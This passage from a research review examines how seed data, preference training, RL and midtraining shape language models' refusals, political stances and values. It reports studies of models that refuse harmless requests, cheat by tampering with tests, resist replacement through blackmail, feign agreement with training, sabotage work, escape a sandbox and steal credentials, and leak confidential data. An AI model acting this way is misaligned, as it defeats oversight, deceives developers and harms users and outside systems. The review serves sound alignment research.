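| Malicious conversations with a harmful answer | 40.9% | 9.9% |
| Harmless conversations with a needless refusal | 15.1% | 11.6% |

RL corrected the intervention rate, which the reward scored directly. Guo and colleagues did not train a monitor on the original seed data mix, so it is unknown whether balancing it helped.

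### What a direct test would need

Few experiments vary the share of refusals in the seed data and then run the same RL. Mu and colleagues come closest, but adding their synthetic refusals changed the rate, triggers and wording of refusals all at once. They varied proportions only in the RL prompts, where a higher proportion of requests that should be refused made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests.

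A direct test would keep the seed prompts fixed and change only the answers, because adding more harmful requests would raise the overall share of refusals without adding any mistaken ones. For example, different seed sets could include refusals to 5%, 20% or 50% of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and to every harmful request. Other seed sets could keep the 20% rate but confine the needless refusals to one topic, or change only the refusals' opening phrase.

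The researchers would then run RL separately several times on each seeded model with each of three rewards. The first would score safety alone, the second safety and helpfulness, and the third safety, helpfulness and wording. They would need to test the models on topics and phrasings that RL had not used. They would also need to estimate, before RL, how often each model sampled the alternative answers and openings. Otherwise they could not tell whether a skew persisted because the reward ignored it or because the model never sampled the alternatives.

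## Stances set in supervised training and their fate under later training

Opinions are harder to study than refusals because most contested questions have no agreed right answer to reward. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to the direct test that research on refusals still lacks. The researchers trained copies of the same base models on one of two seed sets with different mixes of opinion, then applied the same later training to both groups and measured the models' opinions throughout.

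The later training used PPO with a learned reward model, DPO and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) for preference optimisation. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the other answer, by a set margin.

### Measuring a stance

The test questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues kept questions that call for a value judgment and chose 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate change and the death penalty. One of the 550 is whether "we should close the gates and stop immigration".

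The model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. For each topic, the researchers averaged GPT-4o's probabilities for the three labels to get a stance profile, such as 20% support, 70% neutral and 10% oppose. Two of the researchers labeled 100 answers by hand, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 92%.

A profile shows the direction of an opinion but not the reasons for it, so economic and cultural objections to immigration count as the same stance. Some of the topics fit the labels badly. It isn't obvious what it means to support "elections and politics", and the topic for questions about race is "racism", so GPT-4o could label an answer in favour of anti-racist policies as either support or opposition.

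### Two seed sets, two profiles

The researchers fine-tuned four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. One seed set, WildChat, had about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between people and OpenAI's chat models. The other, Alpaca, had about 47,000 instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model.

Among the examples closest to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. An earlier version of the paper gives 62.8% and 61.9%, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the two sets differ clearly in both versions. In a sample of WildChat's neutral answers, 62% were refusals to take a side, in the style of GPT-3.5.

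The models took on these profiles. SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 73 percentage points on abortion and 38 on immigration. SFT on Alpaca raised the supportive share by 15 points on both topics and changed the neutral share by 10 points or less. When asked whether abortion should be completely legal and free, the base model answered that it should be legal in the first three months. The WildChat version replied that it had no personal opinions and set out both sides, while the Alpaca version answered yes.

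Most of these changes were complete within the first 9% of training. The researchers seem to have saved their first checkpoint at that point, so the changes may have happened sooner. But the first WildChat checkpoint came after 500 updates, or about 64,000 examples, which is more than many whole seed sets contain.

This is good evidence that seed data sets the direction of a model's stances, but weaker evidence that the model copies the seed proportions, because the 72.3% and 67% figures are pooled over all topics. WildChat's neutrality on abortion is not a skew if the finished model should avoid taking sides.

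### Ordinary preference pairs

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the seeded models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report little or no change in stance. The table shows how much the neutral share changed, in percentage points, during SFT and during later training on UltraFeedback for Llama 3 3B seeded with WildChat.

| Topic | SFT on WildChat | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
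|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +73 | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | +38 | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | +25 | −18 | −10 | −24 |

The effect of later training can fairly be called "minimal" for abortion but not for climate change, where PPO raised the supportive share by 20 points and SimPO by 27. SimPO removed nearly all the neutrality that SFT had added, and PPO removed about 70% of it. Neither method restored the base model's mix of stances. SFT had turned opposing answers into neutral ones, and the later training turned neutral answers into supportive ones, so the model ended up more supportive than it had been before any fine-tuning.

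The researchers attribute the mostly small changes to the preference data. In both datasets, they found that the two answers in most pairs took almost the same stance, and the preferred answer was usually better in style or tone. With so little difference in reward between stances, the selection equation also predicts little drift.

A small difference in stance could also explain the climate result. The comparison pools pairs on all topics, so it could hide a modest preference for supportive answers on one topic. But DPO raised opposition on climate change and immigration by 10 points each, using the same pairs that shifted models towards support under PPO and SimPO, so the data alone don't determine the direction of drift.

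### Pairs that take opposite sides

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the paired answers clearly disagree. They selected 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer in favour and one against for each. They made two versions of the dataset, one marking the supportive answer as better and the other marking the opposing answer as better.

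The researchers report that PPO left the stances from SFT largely unchanged. DPO strongly amplified stances the model already held but only partly shifted it towards those it rarely expressed. SimPO had modest effects. In their main example, immigration in the WildChat-seeded Llama model, DPO raised support by 53 points when the preference data favoured supportive answers and opposition by 46 points when the data favoured opposing ones.

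The results across all 11 topics are less clear-cut. The table averages the published changes and shows how many percentage points the preferred stance gained.

| Seed set | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

DPO moved the WildChat-seeded model slightly further towards opposition than towards support. Opposition rose by 90 percentage points on abortion, 81 on the death penalty, and more than 50 on climate change, economic policy and gender. Because each increase exceeded 50 points, opposition must have become the majority stance on all five topics, even though SFT had made it rare.

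Wording from the seed data could persist after later training changed the stance. After DPO with supportive answers preferred, the model's reply to the question about free and legal abortion began "As an AI, I support the right to access safe, legal" care. The reply was no longer neutral, but its "As an AI" opening came from WildChat's neutral refusals. This is a single sample, but the synthetic pairs differ mainly in stance, so training on them should leave much of the phrasing unchanged.

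PPO did change stances when the seed data was Alpaca. It raised opposition on every topic, by 16 to 54 points, and by more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. However, the paper prints identical changes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3-4B, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong, and the result may hold for only one model.

### Why PPO moved one model and not the other

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and they report that a weaker penalty allowed more drift. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation if PPO moved the Alpaca-seeded model so far under the same recipe. The penalty was also fairly weak. With its coefficient of 0.05, a stance 100 times rarer than its rival before PPO would become more common than the rival at the optimum once its answers earned about 0.23 more reward.

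Coverage is a better explanation, because PPO can reward opposition only when the model expresses it. In the Alpaca-seeded model, DPO training towards support cut opposition by 5 to 36 points, depending on the topic, so at least that share of its answers had expressed opposition. The same training cut opposition in the WildChat-seeded model by at most 8 points, and by 2 or less on most topics, probably because the model had so little opposition to remove. DPO doesn't have this limitation, since its pairs already contain opposing answers.

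This explanation doesn't cover every case. PPO with supportive answers preferred also failed to shift the WildChat-seeded model's stance, even though that model still supported climate action in a good share of its answers. The reward model was trained only on answers that took a side, so it may not have scored neutral answers clearly below supportive ones.

DPO's larger effect on the WildChat-seeded model could also come partly from its learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 20 times the rate used for PPO and SimPO. All three settings follow recommendations from earlier papers, so the experiment compares typical recipes rather than the algorithms themselves. However, PPO still changed the Alpaca-seeded model at the lower rate.

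SimPO's small numbers also make one change easy to miss. When opposing answers were preferred, the Alpaca-seeded model's support fell by 11 points on average, but 9 of those points went to neutral answers and only 2 to opposition. That might satisfy a developer who wanted to reduce a one-sided stance, but it would not satisfy one who wanted a particular share of answers to take the opposite view.

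### What DPO's loss rewards

The researchers suggest that DPO favours existing stances because its signal is strongest when the seeded model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. The loss function doesn't support this. For each pair, let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, and the strength of the push on Δ is

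β / (1 + e^(βΔ)).

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the seeded model's original preference between the two answers cancels out. Δ is therefore zero, and every pair receives a push of β/2.

Training can shift the log-odds of two stances equally and still change their shares by different amounts. Suppose it multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by 20. A stance that starts at 30% rises to about 90%, a gain of 60 points, while one that starts at 5% rises to 51%, a gain of 46, and so looks only partly adopted. A stance that starts at 80% would gain only 19 points because it has little room to grow, so a small change in share doesn't necessarily mean that the training signal was weak.

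The paper also states that a smaller β in DPO keeps the model closer to the reference and produces less drift. This is the reverse of the usual reading, and of the same paper's description of PPO, where a larger β holds the model in place. Under the formula above, the push from a pair falls to half its starting strength when βΔ reaches about 1.1. This requires the log-odds to rise by about 1.1 at β = 1 and by about 11 at β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore lets each pair move the model further before the pair's influence fades.

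A smaller β weakens the first updates proportionally, which could reduce drift in a short run with plain gradient descent. But the researchers used Adam, an optimiser that rescales steps according to the size of recent gradients and so cancels most of this effect. The sentence about DPO's β probably has the direction backwards, so it is a poor basis for choosing a setting.

### Values in Olmo 3

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) compares the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, which was built with a full production-style recipe. The method, described in a longer account of the work, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), uses 43,960 queries, each of which makes the model choose implicitly between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. A judge model scores how strongly each answer favours either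 value, and a statistical model turns the scores into a ranking of all 265.

The ranking changed most during the Instruct line's own SFT and during DPO, less during the earlier SFT on long reasoning, and least during RL. The researchers suggest that RL had little effect because Olmo's RL used only verifiable rewards.

In Olmo, values related to safety rose during SFT, which included explicit safety data, and fell again during DPO. This qualifies the finding of Bhatia and colleagues that ordinary preference data changes little, though the two studies measure different things. A model could become more willing to comply with risky requests without changing its view on immigration. The Olmo result also fits the idea that the difference between paired answers matters. Before any DPO, Sun and colleagues compared the model's internal activations on the preferred and rejected answers to predict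 how its values would change. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that a seemingly random 1% of a dataset gave predictions similar to those from the whole dataset, so the signal was spread widely through the data. That would make a value skew hard to spot by reading individual examples, since each pair may lean only slightly in one direction.

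For many values, the answers that the test counts as most favourable are refusals. For instance, a model can show respect for intellectual property by declining a request. A change in the refusal rate can therefore look like a change in dozens of values at once. The researchers built a second test with queries and model answers chosen to avoid refusals. Changes in different values were still related, but less strongly, so refusals explain part of the pattern but probably not all of it.

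### Gemini with and without later training

Google DeepMind made a simpler comparison on much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal update from the company's interpretability researchers, starts with the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers gave these models only SFT, on Gemini's own mixture of seed data, and compared them with the production versions, which had also been through the later stages. The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

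- how often the model made the wrong choice in single-prompt alignment dilemmas, and how often it recognised that it was in a test
- how often it refused harmless requests that look harmful, and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely
- how often it cheated when asked to speed up a program timed by a script it was not allowed to edit
- how often various behaviours appeared in its responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts

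The SFT-only and production models scored similarly across these tests, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that pre-training and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, and that SFT is a promising stage for changing it.

The result on cheating is the most striking, because RL on coding tasks is an obvious way for a model to learn to exploit a check. If the SFT-only models cheat about as often as the finished ones, most of the tendency must be present before the later stages begin. The later stages may still have had an effect, by removing some kinds of cheating and adding others.

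The user-prompt comparison is less sensitive than its size suggests. The researchers warn that many of the behaviours flagged by their automatic raters are probably false positives, which can hide real differences between models. If a behaviour truly occurs in 1% of one model's responses and 2% of another's, and the rater also flags 5% of responses without it, the twofold difference shrinks to measured rates of about 6% and 7%.

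Google DeepMind explicitly declines to extend the claim to other model families or future versions of Gemini. In replies to the post, one reader suggested that Gemini's safety RL might be ineffective, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence of what stronger RL could do. Another asked how the pre-trained models behaved before SFT. Without that baseline, the experiment can't separate the effects of pre-training from those of SFT. Others asked whether the SFT data and settings matched those of the production models, and whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model that had been given special instructions.

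SFT trains a model on example answers, which people or a model may have written. The post does not identify who or what wrote Gemini's seed answers. If a model already trained by RL wrote them, RL could have shaped the SFT-only versions too.

### Seed data from a model already trained by RL

This could mislead a developer. Suppose a company's first model cheats on 30% of coding tasks, and RL with a better check cuts the rate to 10%. The company then uses that model's answers as seed data for a second model, which cheats on about 10% of tasks before its own RL begins. RL has little left to correct in the second model, so a developer comparing its checkpoints would credit SFT with the low rate, even though it came from RL on the first model.

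Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026), a follow-up from the same team, gives direct evidence that traits can pass from one model to another in this way. The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, collected answers from several teacher models, and trained the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set of answers. Because the prompts and the starting model stayed fixed, any difference had to come from the answers.

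Two traits depended strongly on the teacher. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, Flash often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Neither trait persisted when the answers came from the original Olmo data or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The answers to only 734 of the 10,000 prompts accounted for most of the difference in doubts about the date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

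Flash, the student, doubted the date less often than its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but blackmailed more often. A third trait, expressing distress after repeatedly being told that an answer was wrong, depended on the prompts and hardly at all on the teacher. So a teacher's habits can shift a student in the same direction without determining how far, and some traits may not transfer at all.

The experiment shows that seed answers can carry a teacher's behaviour, whatever produced it, but not that RL gave Gemini 3.1 Pro either trait. The researchers note that a developer could first instil a behaviour in a teacher by RL and then pass it on. Developers already do this with abilities. For example, DeepSeek seeded R1 with solutions from R1-Zero, and Qian and colleagues seeded other models with a small model's plans.

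The same may be true of the stances in *Value Drifts*. WildChat's neutral answers came from chat models that OpenAI had trained with RL from human feedback, so when Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT made Llama decline to take sides, they were probably seeing, in part, the effect of that earlier RL. SFT did set the models' stances in the training runs they studied, but this doesn't show that RL generally has little influence on stances.

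To separate the two influences, a developer could have a teacher model answer the same prompts before and after its own RL, then fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each set of answers. Any difference in the copies' stances before their own RL would measure how much the teacher's RL had affected them through the seed data. Running the same RL on both copies would show whether that difference lasts.

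## The argument for shaping values early

*Value Drifts* traced most of its models' stances to SFT, and Gemini models that had only been through SFT behaved much like the finished ones in safety tests. Results like these support the view that developers who care about a model's values should concentrate on its early training data. The argument has four premises:

1. Early training fixes a model's value-laden dispositions, such as its honesty or its willingness to break rules.
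2. Later RL mostly rewards success at tasks and carries little information about values.
3. Dispositions that the reward ignores tend to persist.
4. Developers can put the values they want into early data.

If all four hold, a given amount of effort does the most good when it goes into early data. This can be seed data, or documents that developers add to pre-training or mid-training, a stage between pre-training and SFT in which the model still learns from plain documents.

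Later training can change values that a model learned early. In *Value Drifts*, DPO on pairs of opposing answers turned a rare stance into the majority view on several topics. Early values seem to last when later training doesn't target them, so the argument for shaping values early depends heavily on what RL rewards in practice.

### How rewarded cheating spreads

If a model can pass a program's tests by tampering with them, RL that rewards passing reinforces cheating. This training may also change the model's values, even though the reward measures only whether the tests pass. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov summarise an example that researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in November 2025. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat, then ran RL on coding tasks from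 Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and it also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged work and feigned agreement with its training.

Preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and using inoculation prompting each limited the spread. Inoculation prompting gives the model an explicit context for the cheating during training, so the cheating generalises less. Without such measures, training on a reward with loopholes can considerably shape a model's values.

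Later studies found that cheating spread less to other misbehavior. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, which cheated consistently but misbehaved more widely only in some runs. Yudelson and Ivanov then left out the documents about cheating and trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B by RL alone, on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. Both models came to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

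The cheating carried over to some unfamiliar tasks, but wider misbehaviour stayed near zero on all but one of the six tests that Anthropic's researchers had used. Kimi sometimes failed the remaining test even before training. Telling the models never to cheat, while still rewarding them for cheating, did not make them misbehave more widely either.

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the missing documents may explain the difference. A model that has read about cheating as a single trait may associate it with a malicious character, and take on more of that character when RL rewards cheating. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that only discuss Claude's tendency to cheat can make cheating more or less common. If Yudelson and Ivanov are right, early data partly determines what a model learns from a faulty reward.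 But the RL in the newer study may also have been too weak, or too concentrated on software tasks, to produce a broader change.

A much larger experiment did produce serious misbehaviour. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues ran RL on a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models, using 80 production environments that they knew had loopholes. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint before RL never made unauthorised attacks, so this is good evidence that RL on tasks can create a disposition, or at least bring out one that was not visible before.

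The trained model still appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or offered no high reward for misbehaviour. RL had changed its conduct in one kind of situation but not in others, so a developer could easily miss the change. The researchers deliberately used faulty environments to simulate a training run without Anthropic's usual precautions. However, OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward without special prompting, so attention to the grader also occurs outside such experiments.

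Developers can also design RL to reward good values. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small share of conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an otherwise ordinary RL run at OpenAI. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks than a model with the same starting point and the same amount of RL. In another run, where the trait conversations covered only health, the model also improved on tests of deception and cheating outside health.

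RL's lack of training signal about values is therefore partly due to the choice of reward. The OpenAI result is also evidence against the conclusion that effort is most effective when it goes into early data, because a small amount of late training had broad effects. It doesn't show which is more effective, since the researchers did not put the same effort into seed data.

### Values and the source of capabilities

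On another view, a model's values come mostly from whichever stage of training builds its capabilities. The habits a model relies on in long projects presumably form while it learns to complete them. A small amount of separate values training might then have as little effect as a single ethics class has on a student's later conduct.

The implications for early data depend on which stage builds the model's capabilities. Pre-training supplies most of a model's knowledge, and RL relies on solutions that the starting model can already find at least occasionally, so the argument could support intervening even earlier than SFT. But if the ability to pursue long tasks comes mainly from RL, seed data should matter less as RL runs grow. The model with 80 faulty environments fits that prediction. The Gemini comparison fits it less well, unless Gemini's seed answers already reflected a teacher model's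 RL.

The link itself is also open to doubt. Even a perfect reward for coding does little to change a model's attitude to human control, because coding exercises seldom put that control at stake. The important factor may instead be how closely a training stage resembles the way people use the model. A direct test would be to give models different values early in training and then put them all through the same heavy RL.

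### Value-laden pre-training and mid-training

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested intervening at the earliest possible stage, pretraining. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic articles, stories and other documents about AI systems behaving either well or badly when the stakes are high. Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

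| Training text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers then gave every model the same SFT and DPO. When given a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The early difference persisted through both stages of post-training, although the safety examples in those stages mostly concerned other risks, such as toxic content.

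The documents did not have to come early, though. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the final 1% of base-model training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. A LessWrong commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* also guessed that the documents' content mattered more than their position in training. If so, the experiment is stronger evidence for training on documents about values than for doing so at the start.

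Tice and colleagues did not test RL. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) did, using the same synthetic documents. The researchers made three versions of a pre-trained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of text describing well-behaved AI, another on the same amount describing badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

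On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the versions still differed in the expected order, but by less. On most tests in ordinary chat, the versions trained on documents about good and bad AI behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the version trained without documents. Averaged over tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three versions were indistinguishable. The chat results suggest that training on documents about alignment problems made the subject more salient to the model, however the AI in the documents behaved. The values in the documents therefore lasted mainly in tests that resembled the documents. OpenAI tried only one kind of document, and the effects of other kinds may last better.

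Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents that explain the reasons for a desired behaviour. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two models on identical statements of preference about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before this, they had trained one model on documents that explained the preferences by a concern for affordability, and it went on to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport. They had trained the other on documents that explained the preferences by a liking for American things, and it went on to endorse more pro-American political opinions. The same seed examples thus led to different values, depending on the documents used earlier in training.

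In a more realistic test, the model plays a company's email agent that finds out it may soon be replaced and can take harmful action to prevent this. Training on documents that explain how to think about self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, reduced misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Either step alone reduced it much less. Models trained on the documents also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for comparable results. But on Qwen3-32B, the advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues used a large amount of fine-tuning data that included written reasoning. Their experiments did not include RL.

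### How little later data it takes

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training overrides such documents. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of mid-training documents describes AI dispatchers who follow a charter of rules based loosely on equality, and another describes dispatchers who minimise cost. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, then tested them on cases where the motives conflict.

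After mid-training on 190 million tokens about one of the two motives, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crews 92% of the time if it had read about minimising cost. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive, these rates fell to 13% and 46%. The model that had largely stopped following the charter still knew its rules and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who checked the model's values only by asking about them would not have noticed the change.

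This result is compatible with the gains that Li and colleagues found, because the later data differed. Their fine-tuning examples agreed with the documents, whereas Baines and colleagues included examples that contradicted them. Documents seem to help a model interpret later examples that don't make its motive clear, but to lose much of their influence once even a few examples clearly contradict them. Seed sets and RL environments for large models are so varied that a developer could hardly rule out a conflict with the documents in 2% of them.

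Charter documents also had less effect after RL than after SFT. In a separate comparison using Gemma-4-26B-A4B without written reasoning, they raised the share of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after SFT, but by only 8 after RL. The effect was smaller after RL even though the RL tasks rewarded the same choice whichever motive produced it. A possible explanation is that comparing prices is easier than applying every rule of the charter, so choosing by price would lead to the rewarded answer more often and RL would reinforce it. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then chose by price.

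The documents also did not reliably teach rules that no fine-tuning example demonstrated. One experiment left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning data. Charter documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those clauses with general descriptions. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting and one fictional task, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that the leading laboratories may have better methods.

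### Filtering seed answers and swapping them

Experiments by Google DeepMind cast doubt on what seems the easiest way to improve the values in seed data, which is to delete the bad examples. Deleting the prompts tied to Gemini 3 Flash's doubts about the date did not remove the doubts, but replacing the answers did. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail, which they linked to 540 of the 10,000 prompts. In these, Gemini's answer, the original Olmo answer, or both involved role-play.

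Using Gemini's answers for only those 540 prompts, and Olmo's for the rest, was enough to produce blackmail. Swapping the two sources removed it. Deleting the 540 prompts from the Gemini data again had almost no effect. The researchers think Flash learned a general readiness to play roles, which leads to blackmail in this scenario.

The table shows how much evidence the experiments provide about each of the seven initial hypotheses for why filtering fails, including for the third trait, the model's distress at being corrected.

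| Why filtering might fail | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter | Still possible |
| The answers carry hidden signals that affect only a student with the same initial weights as the teacher | Unlikely, because teacher and student began from different weights |
| The data tell the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts a Gemini character it met in pre-training | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits did not move together |
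| The remaining answers still imply a character that would have the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts do not cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pre-training | Possible for distress, but not the main cause of date doubts or blackmail |
| Certain prompts cause odd generalisation whatever the answers | Not the main cause of date doubts or blackmail |
| Pre-training alone fixes the trait | Wrong for date doubts and blackmail, because other teachers' answers removed them |

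In random mixes of the two sets of answers, date doubts rose roughly in line with the share of Gemini answers, so they did not depend on a handful of examples. Blackmail appeared with a smaller share of Gemini answers. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts were enough to increase it. Those prompts all came from a safety dataset, and each had drawn a refusal from one of the models.

Both remaining explanations imply that a developer whose seed set over-represents a trait would do better to rewrite some of the answers than to delete them, provided that a teacher without the trait is available. Deleting examples leaves the model without instruction for a situation, so it generalises from the other answers, which probably lean the same way if they come from the same teacher. Replacing an answer with a better one removes the bad example and also shows the model what to do.

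This applies most clearly to traits that run through all of a teacher's answers. Deleting examples can work when a skew is confined to recognisable ones. In the *ASTER* experiments, for instance, removing trajectories with few tool calls improved the model after RL.

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) found a similar problem in training data for agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 sequences of tool calls, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these sequences and measured how often the model leaked confidential information in an unrelated scenario.

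| Fine-tuning data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Sequences with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same sequences with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Sequences written to be harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| The same harmless tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the writer | 11.0% |

Removing the harmful steps made no real difference, but asking for harmless sequences from the start did. Something about the rest of each sequence, perhaps the choice or order of the tools, must have caused the effect. Even the harmless data increased leaking, so part of the rise may come from fine-tuning on tool use in general. The leaking test also uses only one prompt, and Dixit used SFT to imitate RL data without running any RL.

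In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), an extra filter based on a language model removed only one of 1,200 examples from data that a keyword filter had already cleaned. The extra filter did not reduce the students' rate of unsafe behaviour, which was 41.8% with it and 35.5% without it, though individual training runs varied so much that the difference means little.

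*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes planting an unwanted trait in preference data and trying several ways to stop a model from learning it. For broad, diffuse traits, removing individual tokens was less reliable than alternatives such as changing the reward or using inoculation prompting.

### Anthropic's constitution as training material

Anthropic publishes an unusually detailed account of how it trains values. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), released in January, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its general-access models. It is more than 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). In late 2025, a user had extracted an earlier version from Claude Opus 4.5, although it was not in the model's instructions. Anthropic then confirmed that the text was part of Claude's training.

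*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's approach. The model first trains on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Next comes SFT on conversations that apply the constitution to difficult questions, followed by RL in varied environments. Anthropic adopted this approach after Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail and sabotage in fictional tests. Its researchers concluded that the behaviour came mostly from pre-training. Nearly all the safety training had used ordinary chat, which left the model without guidance when it acted as an agent.

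Their experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that the reasons given in seed answers matter more than the actions. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists temptations much like those in the tests. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

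A different seed set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with the constitution, did as well with 3 million tokens as the largest set of temptations did with 85 million. The key step in making it was to have Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution provided. Without that step, misaligned behaviour remained at 19%. As in the swapping experiments, improving the answers worked better than selecting among existing ones.

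The documents and stories helped too, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. To test whether such gains last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model with different early training and gave each the same RL. The versions that began better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. But the RL environments all targeted harmlessness, so they rewarded much the same values as those in the documents. The result is therefore weaker evidence about long RL on coding and maths, where OpenAI saw the effect of its documents fade.

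Results from released models are encouraging but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never blackmail in the test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had both trained on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training, which suggests that the training corrected its behavior only on familiar prompts. Anthropic also improved its RL environments and rewards over the same period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to early data. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL environments encouraged cheating.

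Google DeepMind researchers tried a similar combination of documents and chat examples on Gemini 3 Flash. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that the chat fine-tuning instilled the intended traits robustly, including in unfamiliar situations. This supports the idea that developers can instill values through early data, though it covers only a few chosen traits and not whatever else the model may learn from the data.

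### When the early values are wrong

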